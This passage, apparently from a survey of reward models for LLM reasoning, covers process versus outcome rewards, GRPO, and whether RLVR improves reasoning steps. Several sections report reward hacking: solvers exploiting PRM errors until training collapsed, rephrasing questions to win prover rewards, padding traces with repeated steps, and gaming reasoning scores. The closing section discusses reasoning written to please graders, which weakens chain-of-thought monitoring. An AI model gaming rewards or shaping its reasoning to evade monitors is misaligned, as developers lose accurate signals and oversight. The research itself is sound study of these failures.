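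The evidence that PRMs do worse on longer solutions is stronger for the generative PRM than for the direct one. Lee and colleagues correlated the average number of steps in each of the 14 subjects with each verifier's improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the direct PRM, 0.32 for the direct ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 points, only the generative PRM's correlation is clearly different from zero. But when they grouped individual solutions by length, both PRMs became less accurate than the ORMs as solutions got longer.

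They also found that PRMs do badly on what they call "aha" solutions, which contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. These make up 521 of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions (15.3%) and are the same ones behind the trace-error rates given earlier. The ProcessBench labels don't show whether the solver noticed its mistake and recovered, as the name "aha" suggests.

### Why best-of-N accuracy is poor evidence of error-finding

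Those 521 solutions show how choosing a solution and locating an error can conflict. Lee and colleagues were testing whether a PRM could recognize a correct final answer, so they counted it as wrong if it rejected one of these solutions. ProcessBench's own scoring requires a verifier to reject the same solution and identify the wrong step. When Lee and colleagues increased the PRM from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it accepted fewer of these solutions, which would also happen if the larger model were better at finding the errors.

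Best-of-N has the same bias. It checks only the answer in the chosen solution, so a verifier gets as much credit for choosing trace C of the pencil problem, with its two cancelling errors, as for choosing trace A. It also ignores almost everything about the solutions that the verifier rejects. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' test was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Their solver got it right about 0.1% of the time, or roughly twice in 1,860 attempts, and the PRM ranked a right solution first. That choice is impressive, but the result would have been the same if the PRM had misplaced the error in every wrong solution.

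The ORM in the four-candidate example also chooses the right solution without showing that the others went wrong at step 3. Havrilla and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the ordinary ORM was better than the stepwise ORM at evaluating final answers but worse at evaluating steps.

A verifier with good best-of-N results may still use the intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of ProcessBench solutions with steps from other solutions, leaving the final step unchanged. Both ORMs became much less accurate, and the larger versions lost more accuracy, so they must have used the earlier text. But steps that belong to a different problem are much easier to detect than a sign error.

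### Searching with an outcome-trained model

Search is where the ORM's scores for partial solutions directly affect the result. Yu and colleagues used an ORM trained on every token to guide *beam search*, which works as follows:

1. The solver samples *K* possible first steps.
2. The ORM scores them, and the program keeps the *b* best.
3. The solver samples *K*/*b* next steps from each survivor, which gives *K* prefixes again.
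4. The program repeats the scoring and pruning until the solutions are finished, then returns the one with the highest score.

They argue that an ORM is better suited to this than a model that judges whether steps are correct, because a correct step may still not lead to a solution. Their second task is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 6, 4, 1 and 1, the step 6 + 4 = 10 is valid, but the remaining numbers 10, 1 and 1 can make at most 20. A model that checks arithmetic would mark this step correct, while an ideal ORM would score it 0. Giving valid steps low scores is useful in this search, but it is a fault when the aim is to find errors.

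With 20 candidates at each step, the search solved 78.7% of Game of 24 problems. The solver alone solved 11%, and majority voting over 100 attempts solved 11.7%. On GSM8K, the search reached 84.7% with a solver based on Mistral 7B and 100 candidates per step. Yu and colleagues report that the search often did better than choosing among finished solutions, with fewer samples. They used the best beam size for each value of *K*, which somewhat inflates the search's results, but the Game of 24 result is far too large to be explained by that choice. The search also could not have achieved it if every partial solution had received the same score.

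Uesato and colleagues had less success when they used an ORM to choose each step on GSM8K. Keeping several prefixes may be safer than committing to a single next step, because the search can recover from one bad score. The games are also short, and whether a position is a dead end depends on only a few numbers, so an ORM can learn the values more easily than in a long proof.

In a longer solution, beam search prunes more often, so a noisy score is more likely to make it discard the best prefix. If the best prefix had a 90% chance of surviving each round of pruning, it would survive five rounds only 59% of the time. Partial solutions are also harder to compare than finished ones. *Linking Process to Outcome* distinguishes between ranking separate attempts and ranking continuations of the same prefix, and beam search has to do both. Two continuations of one prefix may differ by a single step,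 and in a 50-step solution the ideal score typically changes by at most 0.07 per step.

Searching more widely increases the risk of choosing a prefix because of an error in its score. If all the prefixes have the same value and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score will overstate that value by about 0.2 on average with 4 prefixes and by nearly 0.4 with 20. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. It calls the guide a PRM but interprets its score as the future usefulness of continuing from a prefix, which is much closer to what an ORM learns than to a judgement of whether the steps are correct.

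A newer method learns from outcome labels and step labels together. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, report that it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search. Their method estimates two probabilities at each step: α, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and β, that it repairs an earlier error. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step *t*, then

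*p*ₜ = *p*ₜ₋₁(1 − α) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)β.

For example, a step with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 would lower *p* from 0.95 to about 0.10. If the next step corrected the mistake, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, *p* would rise to 0.81. The score can therefore recover after a correction, which conditional reward modelling doesn't allow. The 5.6% margin doesn't show how much the formula contributes, because the two PRMs also had different base models and training data.

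### Ranking programs quickly

Developers can check code by running tests, so they use ORMs mainly to save time. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and speed. They trained ORMs with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of right and wrong programs to give each finished program a single score. The table shows results for choosing among 64 programs written by a 7-billion-parameter solver on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

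| Method of choice | Problems solved | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.6% | 64,778 |
| 1.5B ORM | 6.3% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then majority vote | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B ORM | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The ORM was much faster than the full set of tests but far less accurate. Orlanski and colleagues recommend running a few tests first and using the ORM to rank the programs that pass. This recovers most of the accuracy, but nearly all of the gain comes from the tests. Ranking the passing programs with the ORM adds 1 point over majority voting and halves the speed. With a 14-billion-parameter solver, it adds 2.3 points. On HumanEval, a benchmark outside the ORM's training data, majority voting without tests scored 84.2%, compared with 81.4% for the ORM.

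Orlanski and colleagues excluded PRMs partly because they would have to process each program several times. But Lightman and colleagues' PRM scored all the steps of a solution in one pass, so the cost of step labels is a better reason to exclude PRMs.

They also argue that ORMs rank programs with small bugs too highly. Programs that failed the tests had an average rank of 65 out of 128, compared with 97 for programs with syntax errors. This comparison exaggerates the problem when most programs fail. On CodeContests, the tests removed at least 90% of the candidates. If they remove 90%, even a perfect ranking would give the failures an average rank of only about 71.

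The individual bugs are better evidence. In Python, `/` gives a decimal and `//` a whole number, so typing one slash instead of two can break a program. This pattern appeared in 2.9% of all the CodeContests programs and 3.4% of the 16 that the ORM ranked highest. Removing items from a list while looping over it, which can make the program skip some of them, appeared in 1.3% of all the programs and 2.1% of the top 16. This isn't always a bug, but the ORM evidently didn't penalise it. A program with one wrong character looks almost the same as a correct one, and here the ORM failed to detect the error even though it scored the whole program.

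## What outcome rewards teach a reasoning model about its steps

Developers of reasoning models usually train the solver directly on an answer checker's verdicts, without a learned ORM, so an ORM's mistakes about intermediate steps can't affect the solver's training. But the checker still gives only one verdict per trace, and training has to use that verdict to adjust how the solver writes every step.

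### The same advantage for every token

Most of these developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a variant of it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, set out how it works. The solver samples a group of traces for one problem, and the checker gives each trace a reward *R* of 1 or 0. The *advantage* of a trace is

*Â* = (*R* − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of every token in the traces with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the rest. All the tokens in a trace get the same advantage.

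Suppose a group of eight attempts at the pencil problem has three right answers. Two come from traces like A, and one comes from trace C, which has two errors that cancel. The other five traces are like B. Then μ is 0.375 and σ is 0.484.

| Trace | Number in the group | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no errors) | 2 | 1 | +1.291 |
| C (two cancelling errors) | 1 | 1 | +1.291 |
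| B (wrong subtraction) | 5 | 0 | −0.775 |

Training reinforces the wrong subtraction in trace C as strongly as the right one in trace A, and it discourages the correct first step in trace B. But these effects partly cancel across the group. All eight traces start with 5 × 12 = 60, so if they are equally long, the total weight on that step is 3 × 1.291 − 5 × 0.775, or about 0. The total is 2 × 1.291 = 2.58 for the correct subtraction and 1.291 − 5 × 0.775 = −2.58 for the wrong one. On balance, training on this group makes the solver more likely to subtract correctly.

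Suppose the group has seven traces like A and one like C. All eight answers are right, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The solver gets no correction for the errors in trace C. A group with eight wrong answers also has no effect on the solver, even if some of its traces were sound until the last line.

Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong are common once a solver is good at a problem. If it answers correctly 95% of the time, 66% of its groups of eight will contain only correct answers. Chen and colleagues note that such groups become more frequent during training, because the solver gets every easy problem right while failing every attempt at the hard ones. They also found that late in training the solver was more certain of its choices at key tokens in wrong traces than in right ones.

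Their remedy is to add rewards calculated from the solver's own probabilities. One measures how much the written reasoning raises the probability of the final answer, so it can distinguish between traces even when all the answers are right. With these rewards, a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model averaged 55.4% accuracy across five problem sets, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO, although the GRPO figures came from other papers. As Chen and colleagues point out, this reward measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is correct. The last line of trace C makes the answer 7 very likely, so that trace could score as well as trace A.

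### What many samples add up to

The cancellation in the first group is an example of a general result. Averaged over many traces, the reward after a given step is the value of the prefix that ends there. Let π be the probability the solver gives to a step. For the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the expected update is then

Σₜ *V*ₜ ∇ log π(step *t* | *h*ₜ₋₁),

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes the step more likely. Subtracting *V*ₜ₋₁ from *V*ₜ doesn't change this average. The probabilities of all possible next steps must sum to 1, so an equal push on every one of them has no effect. In expectation, training therefore encourages each step in proportion to *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁, the amount by which it changes the solver's chance of success.

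In the earlier set of 100 pencil traces, the correct subtraction raised the value from 0.67 to 0.94, and the wrong one lowered it to 0.03. The average push on them is therefore proportional to +0.27 and −0.64 respectively, even though the checker does not check the subtraction. GRPO follows this formula only approximately because it also divides by σ and limits how far each update can go.

Measuring a step's effect requires averaging verdicts over many traces. A single verdict can have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the ideal score in a 50-step trace typically changes by at most 0.07 per step. Reducing the noise to 0.07 would take about 50 traces through the same step. Traces rarely share a long prefix, so in practice the solver has to learn from similar steps in different problems.

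Even with unlimited samples, the update reinforces steps that raise the solver's chance of success, and those steps are not always correct. It neither reinforces nor discourages an error that leaves this chance unchanged, and such an error would not change an ideal ORM's score either.

### Measuring progress with another model

If developers measured the value after each step, they could also reward the solver for each improvement. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, show that this adds nothing in expectation if the values are the solver's own. Giving these step rewards a weight of *c* changes the multiplier in the expected update from *V*ₜ to

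*V*ₜ + *c*(*V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁) = (1 + *c*)*V*ₜ − *c V*ₜ₋₁.

The last term is the same for every possible next step, so it averages out. This leaves the original update multiplied by 1 + *c*, which is equivalent to a higher learning rate. Measuring the values with extra rollouts could still make the updates less noisy, but it wouldn't change their average direction.

Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress with a different model, the *prover*. A step's reward is the change it causes in the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. In their example, the solver has to find *x* and *y* from 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49. One trace takes the good step of doubling the first equation and subtracting the second. Another contains the false equation 10*x* + 9*y* = 25. The solver usually fails from both points, so its own chance of success barely changes. A very strong prover succeeds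 from both despite the false equation, so it doesn't distinguish the steps either. A useful prover succeeds after the good step and fails after the bad one.

The training signal again depends on the *g* − *b* gap, which is small if the model finishing the solution (the prover) almost always fails or almost always repairs the error. A useful prover can be made by sampling several solutions from the solver and keeping the best, provided the number isn't too large. Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover weaker than the solver can also work if it distinguishes between steps and its judgements don't conflict too much with the solver's.

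They trained verifiers to predict this kind of progress and used them with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new rewards needed about a sixth as many samples as learning from outcomes alone. Earlier automatically labelled PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. Rewarding a strong prover's chance of success, rather than the change in it, produced solvers that only rephrased the question, because the prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing and that step therefore received a high score.

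Setlur and colleagues argue that a solver may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to make progress toward an answer. They reject the conventional view that step rewards should mainly measure mathematical correctness.

### When a correct step hardly changes the chance of reward

In some tasks, outcome rewards give almost no information about individual steps, even if every error matters. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a simplified solver that already knows a fixed set of operations and has to learn which one to use at each step. For each operation they define the ratio

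ρ = P(reward | solver uses it at this step) / P(reward | solver does something else).

They prove that the average update makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Their limiting case is a *parity* task. The input is a list of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The solver goes through the list and decides whether to include each number in the product. Its answer is always right if its choices match the hidden subset, but a single wrong choice makes the product unrelated to the true answer, so it is right half the time by luck.

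Consider an untrained solver that makes every choice by a coin flip. Getting one particular choice right helps only if the other *d* − 1 are right too, which has a probability of 1/2^(*d*−1). So the chance of reward is 1/2 + 1/2^*d* after a right choice and 1/2 after a wrong one, and

ρ = 1 + 1/2^(*d*−1).

With ten numbers, a right choice raises the chance of reward from 50% to 50.1%. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 2 million attempts of each kind. With 20 numbers, the chance rises only to 50.0001%.

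Barzilai and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because wrong steps usually reduce a language model's chance of success by more than this. Their model of ordinary reasoning multiplies the chance of reward by a factor λ for each wrong step, where λ is the chance of recovering from it. The ratio ρ for a correct step is then at least 1/λ, however long the trace is. They also give an upper limit on training time that grows with the square of the number of steps and with 1/(1 − λ). This last factor is about 1.05 if the solver recovers from 5% of its errors and 10 if it recovers from 90%, so outcome rewards discourage errors less when the solver is more likely to recover from them.

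The starting model can also determine which reasoning the solver learns. In one toy example, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the solver makes two choices. One pair of choices always earns the reward, and the opposite pair earns it only when the input is 1. If the solver initially makes the better choice at each step more than a third of the time, training leads to perfect accuracy. Below a third, training settles on the opposite pair and accuracy stays at 50%. The proof covers only this simple solver, which learns from successful traces alone, but Barzilai and colleagues suggest it may explain why RLVR depends so much on the starting model. Consistent with this, Uesato and colleagues found that real solvers trained on final answers made far fewer reasoning errors if they had first learned from human-written solutions.

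### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A solver can also improve its answers without using the steps it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the solver's answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token *k* and force the solver to answer. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and *p*_T the probability after the full reasoning. CIR is the average difference between the two,

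CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the solver is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is 0.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone else could get an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

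They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles and problems. They mostly chose tasks the model could already do some of the time. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason.

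If training had no consistent effect on these measures, scores would fall on about half the tasks by chance. The counts are therefore evidence that RLVR doesn't reliably improve reasoning by these measures, but they don't show that it usually makes reasoning worse. Tasks with higher CIR and SR before training tended to have higher scores afterwards (correlations of 0.40 and 0.62).

On a task that requires applying a series of operations to a grid of numbers, the solver's accuracy rose, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate grids. In geometry, it learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, and both measures rose.

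Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do some of the tasks without reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. The copy was about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on tasks where either measure was high. Outcome rewards thus produced useful reasoning mainly on tasks where the model needed it to get the answer.

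Both measures reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

One of two remedies that worked was to train the model first on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, with the answers left out. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero. Without this step, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RLVR, SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1, and accuracy levelled off near 30%. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and with 512, SR reached 0.75. Final accuracy with more examples was roughly 50% to 63%.

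The other remedy needs no examples and adds a trace's CIR or SR score to its outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A solver could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and still found an improvement.

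Neither measure shows whether the steps are correct. Trace B could score well on both, because its answer of 8 depends on the wrong subtraction and a reader could get 8 from the steps without seeing the question. A solver with low scores may be hard to check, but even a sound solution to an easy problem could have a CIR near zero because the solver knew the answer from the start.

### Whether the reasoning becomes more correct

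Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards do improve the steps. They prove that GRPO favours sound traces on average if sound traces are more likely than unsound ones to end with the right answer. With *s* again the share of sound traces, and *g* and *b* the success rates of sound and unsound ones, the average advantages in a large group are

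(1 − *s*)(*g* − *b*)/σ for sound traces and −*s*(*g* − *b*)/σ for unsound ones.

The gap that determines how much an ORM can learn also determines how much correction the solver gets. The table applies the formula to a solver whose traces are sound 40% of the time, where 95% of the sound traces reach the right answer.

| How often unsound traces reach the right answer | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound |
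|---|---|---|
| 2% (free-form number) | +1.14 | −0.76 |
| 25% (four options) | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| 50% (yes or no) | +0.58 | −0.39 |
| 90% (errors rarely affect the answer) | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that *g* is greater than *b*, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer, and that training may then reinforce wrong reasoning. The theorem also treats unsound traces as a group. If one unsound shortcut succeeded 97% of the time, training would favour it over sound reasoning that succeeded 95% of the time, even if most other unsound traces failed.

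Their experiments address a dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. *Pass@K* is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gets the right answer. Solvers trained with RLVR have a higher Pass@K than the *base model* they started from when *K* is 1, but the base model often catches up when *K* is large. Some researchers have concluded that RLVR only makes the solver more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

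Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for right answers reached through wrong reasoning. Their *CoT-Pass@K* counts an attempt only if the reasoning is right as well. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the written reasoning.) If *D* of *G* sampled traces meet both conditions, it is the chance that a random *K* of them include at least one of those *D*:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*)/C(*G*, *K*),

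where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, suppose two of ten traces have the right answer but only one of those is sound. For five attempts, Pass@5 is 78% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of *K* attempts reaches the right answer, the base model caught up with the trained version and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every *K* up to 1,024. Guessing can especially inflate Pass@K on this exam, since 1,024 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 64% of the time.

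The advantage didn't appear on every set of problems. Both models did well on two easier sets, and the trained version showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the model's training, which used only math problems with whole-number answers.

An 8-billion-parameter model judged all the reasoning, which the researchers list as a main limitation. They ran it several times on each trace and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Its mistakes could bias the comparison either way. If the base model produced 50 flawed traces with the right answer and the judge wrongly accepted 5% of such traces, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed, which would favor the base model. But the judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so it may have rejected some of the base model's solutions for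 being too brief.

Wen and colleagues also followed a solver through training. Among its right answers, the share with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few training steps and kept rising slowly. After 180 steps, the solver answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions were still flawed. GRPO would be slow to fix them because groups with only right answers produce no update.

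### Mixed evidence from other training runs

Other studies find that the effect depends on the task. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained solvers on two problems with known correct sequences. In activity scheduling, the chance of producing the exact correct sequence within 256 attempts rose from 0.14 to about 0.64. In finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, a solver rewarded only for its answer stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Its answers improved, but it remained poor at giving the sequence.

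*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split within a single training run. Reasoning quality rose early on the examples the solver could learn. On the others, the solver sometimes reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and on many of these examples its reasoning quality stayed low throughout training.

Some researchers also think the loss of Pass@K is real. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems where the base model rarely finds a correct approach. If a correct approach appears in 1% of traces, 92% of groups of eight traces won't contain it, and training can commit the solver to a different approach before the correct one has been sampled and rewarded.

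Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in GSM8K solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the internal state of a 1-billion-parameter solver. Over 13 checkpoints of RLVR, the solver's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes' AUROC for one type of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend, and it was equally stable for the other two types. A different probe could distinguish early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (AUROC 0.93), but hardly at all during the reasoning.

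This suggests that the model already represented such errors internally and that RLVR changed how it answered rather than how well it recognised them. But the accuracy gain was small, and the earliest checkpoint had already had 200 steps of training. In one follow-up test, the AUROC in the best layer was about 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. The result comes from one small model doing simple arithmetic.

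### Rewarding the steps instead

If outcome rewards correct the steps only indirectly, the obvious alternative is to reward the steps themselves. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared outcome and step rewards on GSM8K in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using a solver with 0.5 billion parameters. Their step reward was the share of the solver's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long traces. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions but had GPT-4o judge the reasoning on only 45.

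| Reward | Right answers | Logically valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers but the fewest valid traces. The traces were long, sometimes repeated steps and often contradicted themselves. This reward can encourage repetition, because a trace with three correct steps out of four scores 75%, and repeating one of the correct steps raises that to 80%. Adding a small reward for the final answer nearly tripled the share of valid traces. With 45 questions, that increase is too large to be chance, but the difference between rewarding only steps and rewarding only final answers is less certain. The comparison also favours step rewards on accuracy, because the reference solutions contain information that an answer checker doesn't have.

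Most problems have no reference steps to match, so developers would need a PRM, and a solver can learn to exploit a PRM's mistakes. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and another without labels, using a language model's judgement of where the first error was. They then trained three Qwen2.5 solvers with each PRM. The table shows the solvers' accuracy, averaged over three sets of math problems.

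| Reward | Math 1.5B | Math 7B | General 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 43.2% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| PRM trained on human labels | 45.8%* | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| The same PRM, with an answer checker for 10% of the data | 46.5%* | Collapsed | 47.2%* |
| PRM trained without labels | 47.3% | 54.3% | 48.6%* |

The asterisks mark solvers that Gadetsky and colleagues tested at the last checkpoint before the solver began to exploit the reward. With the labelled PRM, training of the 7B mathematical solver collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, while the 1.5B solver lasted several hundred. The unlabelled PRM was more robust, though Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why, and the general 7B solver eventually exploited it too.

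The scores before each collapse suggest that PRM rewards can help, but a developer has to notice the collapse and stop training in time. These scores also measure final answers, so they don't show whether the solvers wrote fewer wrong steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the resulting problem as adding step rewards to GRPO without losing the reliability of an answer checker.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* provides more direct evidence that rewarding the reasoning can improve it. The researchers trained a solver on scores from a problem-specific rubric and counted right answers with flawed reasoning. Sudden jumps to the answer fell from 175 to 50, a drop of 71%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions leaving more room for small slips.

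However, step rewards don't always fix the reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models on problems that combine images and text. With outcome rewards alone, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, but the share of traces whose reasoning didn't match their answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Adding a PRM made little difference. The reward that worked best ranked the traces in each group against one another.

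### Training on the reasoning and monitoring it

Rewarding the steps can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The model can increase its reward by solving the problem better or by writing reasoning that the grader scores highly. In the second case, the reasoning could look sounder without any change in what actually produces the answer, and a monitor that reads it might miss the problems it was meant to catch.

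OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders have no access to the chain of thought during training. This removes the model's direct incentive to tailor its reasoning to the graders. It also means that the graders can penalise a wrong step only through its effect on the output.

Reasoning can become uninformative even when training doesn't score it directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning, wrote traces that were hard to read and mixed languages. Yu and colleagues note that monitoring works only if the reasoning affects the answer and is clear enough to check. In their experiments, outcome rewards often produced reasoning that met neither condition. Their CIR and SR rewards improved the reasoning in both respects, but SR has another model read the reasoning, so the solver may again learn to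 write for a grader. Their preparatory training on 64 worked examples avoids this incentive because no grader scores the solver's own reasoning.
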